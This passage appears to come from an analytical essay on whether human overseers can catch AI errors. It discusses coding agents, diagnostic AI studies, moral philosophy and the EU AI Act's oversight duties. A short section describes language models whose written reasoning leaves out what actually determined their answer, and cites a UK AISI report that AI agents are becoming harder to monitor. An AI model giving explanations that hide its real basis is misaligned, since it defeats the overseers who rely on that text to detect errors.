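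Some evidence supports the first steps of this argument. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites an experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median completeness of their work more than doubled, but their median score on technical questions about the code fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that engineers also break problems down less, use debugging tools less and read less documentation when they work with AI. Some of Anthropic's own engineers worry about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

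These findings show that people understand a piece of code less well when an AI wrote it and that they practise certain skills less, but not that a programmer who has used agents for two years catches fewer dangerous changes than before. A long-term loss of that ability is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that attention falls within a session. The approval rate rose from 93 per cent earlier in 2026 to 97 per cent by August, but that doesn't settle the question either, since agents may have been proposing fewer bad commands.

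Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. Programmers may also get better at directing agents while getting worse at reading shell commands, which is the skill that matters for the duty to review a high-stakes change.

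Losing that skill is rarely the programmer's fault. Unlike Adams at the cinema, a programmer whose employer expects agents to write most of the code has little choice and little chance to stay in practice. An employer who still wants that programmer to approve changes to live systems therefore has to help them remain able to do it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and reviewers who do not benefit when a change is approved. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, much as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. This would show the employer whether the reviewer could still do the job. But as Mitchell and colleagues admit, it is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge the reviewer's performance instead of to decide when the reviewer needs rest or training.

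## Physicians who check an AI they cannot see into

A programmer can usually work out what a shell command will do by reading it, but a physician often can't check an AI's diagnosis in the same way. The output may be a single word, "abnormal", from a system whose calculations no clinician could follow, yet hospitals expect physicians to catch its mistakes. The physician has the authority to disagree and usually some time to think. Of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, only epistemic access is in doubt here.

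### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when a diagnostic AI stops working. Each of the 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. According to the instructions, the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

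The researchers had set the recommendations themselves so that accuracy fell over four stages of ten recordings each. In the last stage, every recommendation was wrong. The heartbeat shown on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which was another sign that something had failed.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half had to classify the recording first and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this procedure cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people catch the AI's errors. The first answers also showed how well these participants did unaided.

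| Stage | AI correct | Participants correct after seeing the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | More often than the AI, less often than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | More often than the AI, less often than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

In the first stage, participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. From the second stage on, they corrected some of the AI's errors but would have done better without the AI. Their unaided first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, so some participants must have changed a correct answer after the AI contradicted it.

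In the last stage, participants who judged first were right 52.1 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 64.6 per cent for the others. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, this gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The result is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it gave no substantial protection when the AI had failed completely.

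Few participants noticed the decline. After the experiment, six of the 48 reported it without a specific prompt, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system.

The physicians did have a clue to the AI's accuracy in how often it disagreed with them. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. She would disagree with a 96 per cent accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, and with an AI that is always wrong on eight in ten. But participants who judged first became less confident in their own answers, even though those answers were as good as before, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy made physicians question themselves instead of the machine. Anyone who believed the figure had some reason to question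 themselves, because a person who is repeatedly contradicted by a system that errs once in 25 cases is more likely to be wrong than the system is.

The setting was artificial. Participants could not examine a patient or order a test, either of which would have made errors easier to catch. The AI also deteriorated within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault might develop slowly or come and go, and so be harder to notice.

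### Bad advice followed and good advice ignored

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

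General training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Both groups had access to ChatGPT's advice, so the trial does not show whether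 flawed advice is worse than none.

A sceptical attitude doesn't seem to protect people from an AI's mistakes either. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses. They did so regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought this one was.

Other results are less clear or point the opposite way. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6 per cent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 per cent of the time without it.

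When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for physicians who never saw it. The difference was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a real effect. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. Because physicians often make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion, a matching error doesn't prove that the physician deferred to it.

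Physicians can also trust an AI too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the AI identified every case of this dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of them. The cardiologists' reporting changed little after they received the AI's assessment, especially among the most experienced. Telling these cardiologists to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped their patients.

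### The locked safe

A physician who faces a wrong recommendation can enter the right diagnosis with one click, just as someone who has forgotten the combination of the safe in Vranas's example can dial the right numbers. But they may not know which diagnosis or numbers are right.

The epistemic condition requires that a person know, or be able to find out, what a duty demands in the situation at hand. If this condition applies to duties, the person at the safe has no duty to open it, and a physician has no duty to correct an error she cannot detect.

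Philosophers disagree about whether the person at the safe "can" open it. On one view the person can, because they are able to make every turn of the dial and the right turns would open the door. Not knowing the combination makes success very unlikely but still possible.

Frances Howard-Snyder rejected this kind of reasoning in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), which argues against the theory that people ought to do whatever would in fact have the best consequences. A novice is able to make each move in some series that would beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, but it doesn't follow that the novice can beat him. She concluded that the theory often requires people to do what they cannot. Erik Carlson replied in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999) that people may well be able to produce the best outcome, and that if there is a sense in which they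 cannot, the theory does not require it of them in that sense.

Vranas likewise denies that the person can open the safe. Both sides agree on the facts about the person and the dial, so the choice between their views depends on what a duty is for. Howard-Snyder's view suits a duty meant to guide an overseer. "Correct the AI's errors" doesn't help a physician who can't tell which diagnoses to change, just as "open the safe" doesn't help someone who doesn't know the combination.

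A physician who has no clue which of an AI's answers are wrong is even less likely to find them all by luck than someone guessing the code to a safe is to open it on the first try. A ten-digit code has ten billion possible combinations. If the AI is wrong in ten of 100 cases, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten cases from the 100, and only one of them picks out exactly the ten errors.

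A person who doesn't know a safe's combination can still open it if they are "able to find out" the combination, for example from a piece of paper in an unlocked drawer. Similarly, a physician who doubts an AI's conclusion about a heart sound can often order an ultrasound scan of the heart. The participants in the heart-sound trial could only replay the recording. But scanning every patient would defeat the purpose of screening them with an AI, so even in a hospital the physician needs some sign of which patients to scan.

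### What is best in fact and what is best on the evidence

Frank Jackson gave a medical example in *Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991). Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. Drug A is the best choice on her evidence, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would cure him and is in fact the best choice.

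Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe drug A. A duty that guides action must therefore depend on the evidence. What is in fact best still matters, because it gives Jill a reason to find out which drug is which if she has time.

For a physician who checks an AI, it would be best in fact to accept every correct diagnosis and reject every wrong one. What is best on the evidence depends on how well she can tell them apart. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the physician alone in 80. If she replaces the AI's answer with her own in ten cases chosen at random, she will on average replace nine right answers and one wrong one. Her own answers will be right in eight of the ten. The number of correct diagnoses is then

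90 − 9 + 8 = 89.

Her checking has cost one correct diagnosis, as well as the time she spent on it.

She might instead override the AI whenever she disagrees with it. Suppose each case is either normal or abnormal, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She will disagree with the AI in 26 cases. In 18 of them the AI is right and she is wrong (20 per cent of 90), and in eight she is right and the AI is wrong (80 per cent of 10). If she overrides the AI in all 26, the number of correct answers falls to 80, the same as if she had worked alone. Although she is a competent physician, she is right in only 31 per cent of the cases where she disagrees with this AI.

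In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians were usually wrong when they overruled a good AI. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9 per cent of the time, but when they rejected it in the other 104, they were right only 31.7 per cent of the time. The close match with the example is a coincidence, since there were more than two possible diagnoses and the clinicians chose which advice to reject. Overall, after seeing the AI's output, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones.

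When there are only two possible answers, overriding the AI improves the total only if more than half of the overrides fall on its errors. If the physician overrides ten cases and the AI was wrong in seven of them, the total rises to 94. To do this, she needs a clue to which recommendations are wrong, such as a noisy recording or a symptom that the AI had no data about. According to the instructions in the heart-sound trial, the AI's training data came from people no older than 21. With a real system, that would be a reason to take extra care with a patient of 70.

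Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from synergy, a more demanding goal that a person and an AI reach when they do better together than either would alone. In the example, any joint result above 90 would count as synergy.

Given her evidence, a physician without any such clue does best to accept all 100 recommendations. The hospital then has her signature on every diagnosis but gets no protection from her review, and it can't fairly blame her for the ten errors. A duty to check helps patients only if she can identify wrong recommendations better than chance.

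All this assumes that the AI still works as advertised. If its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the physician should rely on her own judgement, but she first has to find out that it has fallen, and a single wrong recommendation is little evidence of that. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients.

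### Ignorance that is someone's own fault

Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the person should have known. In the best-known example from Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), a doctor gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. The doctor doesn't know about the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", one that leaves him ignorant when he later has to choose.

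It is easy to blame the doctor for neglecting the journal, but harder to say whether he is also to blame for the injury. When he treated the baby, he did what he thought was best. Another doctor may have neglected the same journal without ever treating a premature baby, and it seems unfair to judge the first much more harshly because of bad luck. But preventing such injuries is one of the main reasons doctors ought to read journals. The driver with epilepsy who ignores the risk of a seizure seems responsible for the crash as well as for the decision to drive. Either way, the doctor has breached a duty he was able to fulfil.

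Michael Zimmerman argued in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that blame for an ignorant act must trace back to something the person did while knowing it was wrong. If the doctor skipped the journal without realising this mattered, we have to look for an earlier fault, and there may be none. On this view, very few people who act from ignorance are to blame for it. A common objection is that people can be to blame if they could reasonably have been expected to know. The objection is especially strong for professionals such as doctors, whose patients rely on them to keep up to date.

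By this standard, the participants in the heart-sound trial were mostly not to blame for trusting the AI. They had neglected nothing beforehand, and the accuracy figure in their instructions was misleading. They might have noticed the mismatch between sound and picture in the last stage, but most people with the same training missed it. A physician who skips a notice that a tool works only for children and uses it on adults is more like Smith's doctor.

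A hospital has less excuse than any of its physicians for missing a fall in an AI's accuracy. Suppose it uses an AI on 1,000 patients a month, and accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent, so monthly errors rise from 100 to 400. A physician who sees ten of those patients encounters about three extra errors and may not recognise any of them. The hospital could detect the rise by comparing a sample of the AI's recommendations with diagnoses that later tests confirmed. If it never checks, it is to blame for its own ignorance and partly to blame for the physician's.

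### Whether explanations supply the missing knowledge

Developers could try to give physicians the missing knowledge by making the AI explain its recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone. Others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a language model, with either little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The step-by-step account helped most. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

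Spitzer and colleagues' data on wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step account repeated its diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation did so 25.0 or 30.6 per cent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Those who saw the ranked list did so much more often, at rates of 63.3 and 80.0 per cent.

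Some of the gain may have come from better advice, since the model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave little or no explanation. Step-by-step explanations kept their advantage over the other formats when the researchers controlled for whether the advice was correct, but had no significant effect when the analysis was limited to cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format. The explanations probably did more to persuade radiologists to accept good advice than to help them reject bad advice. Accepting good advice also benefits patients, but a hospital needs an overseer to reject bad advice.

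*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues more generally for explanations that a developer adds after the fact and that may not match how the system reached its output. It cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI. It also argues that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

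This shows that an explanation can be useful without accurately describing the system's inner workings. But according to the same article, such explanations can't reliably reveal when an AI depends on a spurious correlation, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Physicians most need help with this kind of error because they are unlikely to discover it from the image alone.

Other studies found no benefit. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians made an estimate alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then saw an explanation of it. The explanation did not significantly change how much they relied on or trusted the AI, although their confidence rose. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians often failed to improve their answers, or made them worse, after a biased response from a language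 model. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish its size.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. This match depended partly on the quality and relevance of explanations. But three of the 11 also linked reliance on the AI to problems such as automation bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

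These results are easier to reconcile if explanations help mainly when they contain something the physician can check. If an AI reports a mass in the upper left lung, a radiologist can look there. If it reports that the overall pattern is typical of a tumour, she learns little beyond the diagnosis but may feel surer of it.

### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Language models can write out pages of reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit what determined the answer, even though it appears to show how the model reached it. A physician who reads only the text may have no way to tell whether anything is missing.

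The problem may be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. These findings concern AI agents, whose actions and written reasoning other AI systems often review, rather than medical diagnosis. But a physician who judges a model's diagnosis by its written reasoning depends on the same kind of text.

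Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia mainly because the referral note mentions suspected pneumonia, but then writes a convincing explanation that cites shadows on the X-ray. If the physician checks the image and finds the shadows, she has good evidence of pneumonia, however the model reached its answer. But her check doesn't reveal that the model depends on referral notes, so she has no warning that it may misdiagnose a patient whose note is wrong.

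## What the EU AI Act demands of human overseers

It isn't fair to require a physician to correct an AI's wrong diagnoses if they can't tell which ones are wrong, but the law can require others to make the physician better able to spot the errors. The European Union's AI Act mainly takes this approach. It places duties on the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, but not directly on the individual who oversees the system, unless that individual is also legally the user, as a self-employed physician might be.

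### Which systems, and from when

In the Act's terms, a provider develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system professionally. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or because it is part of a product that safety laws already regulate, such as a medical device.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the oversight duties, mainly because technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

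The Act will not cover every kind of overseer. Diagnostic AI often counts as a medical device, so it falls under the 2028 date. Automated cars come under separate vehicle laws, and the Act's oversight rules do not apply to them directly. A coding agent is not high-risk under the Act merely because it can delete a database.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

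The provider must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

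Most of this list matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of epistemic access, while overriding or stopping it requires causal power. Awareness of automation bias may help a little with self-control. The list leaves out fitting intentions, which no provider could build into a product.

The Act requires overseers to "properly" understand a system's capacities and limitations, a compromise that relaxed an earlier requirement to understand them fully. According to *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), the European Commission first wanted full understanding, but the European Parliament preferred "sufficient" understanding because hardly anyone could fully understand a partly autonomous system.

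Legislators were less careful about the stop button. Griesel and Matschak point out that switching off an AI that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery could kill the patient. Parliament proposed an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk, but the final text requires only that the system halt "in a safe state". If no such state exists, the overseer can only choose between the danger of stopping the system and the danger of letting it run.

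A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A deployer can always comply with this rule, because it can decline to act on an unconfirmed match.

### What the deployer must supply

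Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Suppose an employer uses an AI system to reject unsuitable job applicants, and one recruiter checks 1,200 rejections in an eight-hour day. Competence would mean she can recognise a suitable applicant. Training would cover the mistakes the system tends to make. Authority would let her reinstate an applicant without asking a manager. Support is the vaguest of the four, but it plausibly includes enough time to check each rejection, and her workload allows 24 seconds.

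Griesel and Matschak note that the text does not specify how many qualified people a deployer needs. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Parliament proposed requiring deployers to give overseers the resources to ensure effective supervision. That proposal failed, which suggests that the final duty is weaker. But support must be necessary for some purpose, most obviously the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

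An overseer's authority may be only formal. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, but that existing arrangements penalise that person. A recruiter, for instance, falls behind her daily target whenever she stops to read an application.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The employer can do this even if the recruiter can't catch individual errors.

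Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, originally required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent," that their staff knew enough about AI. Under Regulation 2026/1744, they now only have to support the development of this knowledge, and need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. An employer that runs a good course therefore complies with Article 4 even if the recruiter learns nothing from it. From December 2027, however, the employer would breach Article 26(2) if it assigned her to oversee the system and she lacked the necessary competence.

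### Doctors and carriers

French lawyers distinguish an obligation of means, a duty to make a proper effort, from an obligation of result, a duty to bring about an outcome. The jurist René Demogue introduced the distinction in the 1920s to reconcile two rules in the Civil Code. One required a debtor to take reasonable care, while the other made a debtor liable for failing to perform unless the failure had an outside cause.

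A doctor usually has an obligation of means. In the 1936 *Mercier* case, about a patient injured by X-ray treatment, France's highest civil court held that a doctor promises conscientious and attentive care, consistent with current science, but does not promise a cure. A patient who sues must therefore prove that the care fell short of that standard.

A carrier had an obligation of result. In 1911 the same court held that a carrier must bring its passengers to their destination safe and sound. An injured passenger did not have to prove carelessness. The carrier could escape liability by proving *force majeure*, an outside event that it could neither foresee nor prevent.

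*Force majeure* resembles the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it excuses less. If a hidden defect makes a bus's brakes fail, the carrier is liable even if it could not have prevented the crash, because the defect arose within its own business. French courts tend to impose obligations of result on people who control most of what determines the outcome. An overseer usually controls much less, and is more like a doctor in this respect.

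### Classifying the duties

The Act does not use the French terms, so classifying its duties requires interpretation. Where Articles 4, 14 and 26 require a result, it is a limited one, such as a working stop button, rather than a guarantee that an AI system will harm nobody.

| Duty | Who has it | Most plausible class | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy, 4(1) | Provider and deployer | Means | How much support is enough |
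| Make effective oversight possible, 14(1) | Provider | Result | How many errors an effective overseer catches |
| Enable awareness of automation bias, 14(4)(b) | Provider | Disputed | Whether a warning is enough |
| Enable overseers to override and stop the system, 14(4)(d) and (e) | Provider | Result | What counts as a safe state |
| Act only on identifications that two people confirmed, 14(5) | Deployer, with the provider's measures | Result | When a waiver is justified |
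| Assign competent, trained people with authority, 26(2) | Deployer | Result | What level is "necessary" |
| Give them support, 26(2) | Deployer | Closer to means | Whether support includes time and colleagues |
| Monitor the system, 26(5) | Deployer | Means | How closely |
| Suspend a system that may present a risk, 26(5) | Deployer | Result | What counts as a reason to suspect one |

The Act's demands depend mostly on the meaning of "effectively overseen". On a lenient reading, the provider must take the steps a careful provider would take to make oversight effective. On a stricter reading, an ordinary trained overseer must be able to catch serious errors in realistic conditions. The strictest reading would make the provider liable whenever a serious error gets through, but this is hard to reconcile with the text, which requires only that oversight "aim" to prevent or minimise risks.

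The stricter reading fits the wording best, because Article 14(1) requires that people "can" effectively oversee the system. On this reading, the provider has an obligation of result, and the required result is the ability to oversee. An overseer can therefore miss an error through bad luck or carelessness without putting the provider in breach.

### What a claimant would have to prove

Authorities can fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching these oversight duties. The Act gives injured people no right to damages, so a suitable applicant whom the system rejected would have to sue under national law, and might cite a breach of the Act as evidence of fault.

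If the duty were to prevent wrongful rejections, she would have to prove only that the system wrongly rejected her and that this harmed her. If the duty is to make effective oversight possible, she must prove that an ordinary recruiter with this software and workload could not have caught such errors. The 24 seconds would be strong evidence of that. If the duty is only to make a proper effort, she must show what a careful company would have done and that this one did less. That is harder to prove, especially if every other employer also gives its recruiters 24 seconds.

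Under either of the last two readings, the applicant must also show that better oversight would have made a difference. Suppose a proper review catches 60 of every 100 such errors and the hurried one catches none. She can't prove that the error in her case would have been among the 60. French courts sometimes award compensation for the lost chance, which here would be 60 per cent of her loss.

### Being aware of a bias and resisting it

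Automation bias is the hardest item on the provider's list to classify. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will only tell overseers that the bias exists. This may do little good, since even a 20-hour course did not remove the bias among the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

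Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notification is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The provider must therefore check whether its measures make overseers aware of the bias. On this reading, what looks like a duty to try to raise awareness is a duty to succeed in raising it. They add that awareness may not be an adequate remedy, in which case effective oversight would also require measures that reduce the bias itself.

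The provider cannot do all of this alone. It controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read a matching duty into Article 26(2), which doesn't mention the bias. This seems right in the recruiter's case, because her employer set her target of 1,200 and an on-screen warning wouldn't give her more time.

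Proving that the bias occurred is difficult. A single missed error is weak evidence, because the recruiter may have agreed with the system after reading the application. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the working conditions and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Someone would still have to know which decisions were wrong. In one example, a provider treats selection as unfair if a group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of the best-performing group's. If four of ten men and three of ten women get interviews, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the selection counts as unfair. It would have passed this test if one more woman had been interviewed. EU discrimination law doesn't depend on a threshold of this kind.

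Providers might also make overseers too distrustful of the system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names automation bias but not its opposite, so a provider may find it safest to encourage distrust. Overseers would then reject good recommendations as well as bad ones, which would harm the deployer and the people the decisions affect.

### A powerless person who follows the procedure

The recruiter can meet an obligation of means without protecting any applicant, even though such an obligation seems to solve the problem of unfair duties by requiring only what a person can do. She can attend the course, read the warning, open all 1,200 files and click "confirm" on each, and her employer can present the record of her clicks as proof of its diligence.

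The doctor's obligation is more demanding than this. The care must be consistent with current science, so a doctor who conscientiously performs a useless treatment is still in breach. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly propose that technical standards for oversight should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. An employer could not then defend a 24-second review if research showed that such reviews catch almost nothing.

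Under data protection law, whether a decision counts as automated already depends on more than an overseer's formal powers. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even if an employee of the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company may comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what data protection law treats as an automated decision.

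### Checklists and tests

Ben Green (not the critic of the Uber investigation) raised the problem of powerless overseers before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require of them. He also thought the policies made flawed algorithms look acceptable. He wanted government agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. The Act addresses overseers' abilities in some detail but does not expressly require deployers to produce such evidence.

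*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. One is for an auditor to use a checklist, asking whether the overseer has had training, whether someone has told her about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This takes few resources, but the answers can all be yes even when the oversight is useless. The other is for researchers to observe overseers at work and measure how many bad outputs they catch.

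The employer could plant 50 wrongful rejections among the recruiter's 1,200. If she caught five of them, the employer might still pass the checklist, but nobody could reasonably call the oversight effective. It would be much harder to argue that she was powerless if she caught 45. Such tests require expertise, the results may not apply to other workplaces, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat them as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could justify theirs after the fact as the best one possible.

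According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate the law's requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that one on quality management became applicable on 14 October 2026. The standard on human oversight was still a draft that autumn, open for public comment until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, includes clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These are the right subjects, because a company that had to measure reaction times and test for automation bias could not rely on a training certificate and a stop button alone.

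### Whether the law may demand the impossible

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law, one of which is to require the impossible. A teacher may ask pupils for more than they can do and praise what they achieve, but an official who finds that someone has broken an impossible rule must either punish that person unjustly or overlook the breach, which weakens respect for the law. A legal duty on the recruiter to catch every wrongful rejection would create this dilemma every day.

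Courts do, however, hold people to an objective standard of care, even when they personally can't meet it. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English landowner ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgement, but the court asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal required a learner to drive as well as a competent, experienced driver, which no learner can do.

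The objective standard is easier to defend as a rule about who pays than as a rule about who deserves blame. Someone has to bear the cost of a learner's accident, and the learner, who usually has insurance, chose to drive. Fuller similarly accepted that companies using explosives may have to pay for damage even when they were careful, because they know about this liability when they enter the business. An employee assigned to watch an AI has less choice, which is one reason to make her employer pay for her mistakes.

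The standard also protects overseers, because it depends on what a reasonable person in their position would do. If nearly all trained recruiters would miss an error when given 24 seconds to find it, missing it isn't negligent. The standard is harsh only to overseers who are less able than most people in the job.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators who mandate a task people can't reliably perform are in effect mandating a breach of duty. This objection would be decisive if the Act required individual overseers to succeed, but Article 14 regulates the design of the system, and a provider that can't make its system possible to oversee can still comply by not selling it. The objection applies better to an employer that turns the Act into a term of the recruiter's contract, such as "ensure that no suitable applicant is rejected".

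Htin analyses negligence with the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L.

When a precaution only sometimes works, the right-hand side should be the expected loss that it would avoid. Suppose one rejection in 100 is wrongful and costs the applicant 5,000 euros, and the recruiter's time costs 48 euros an hour. A five-minute review costs 4 euros. If it catches half of the wrongful rejections, it avoids an expected loss of

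0.01 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 25 euros,

so the employer is negligent if it omits the review. A 24-second glance costs only 32 cents, but if it catches nothing, it is a waste of money.

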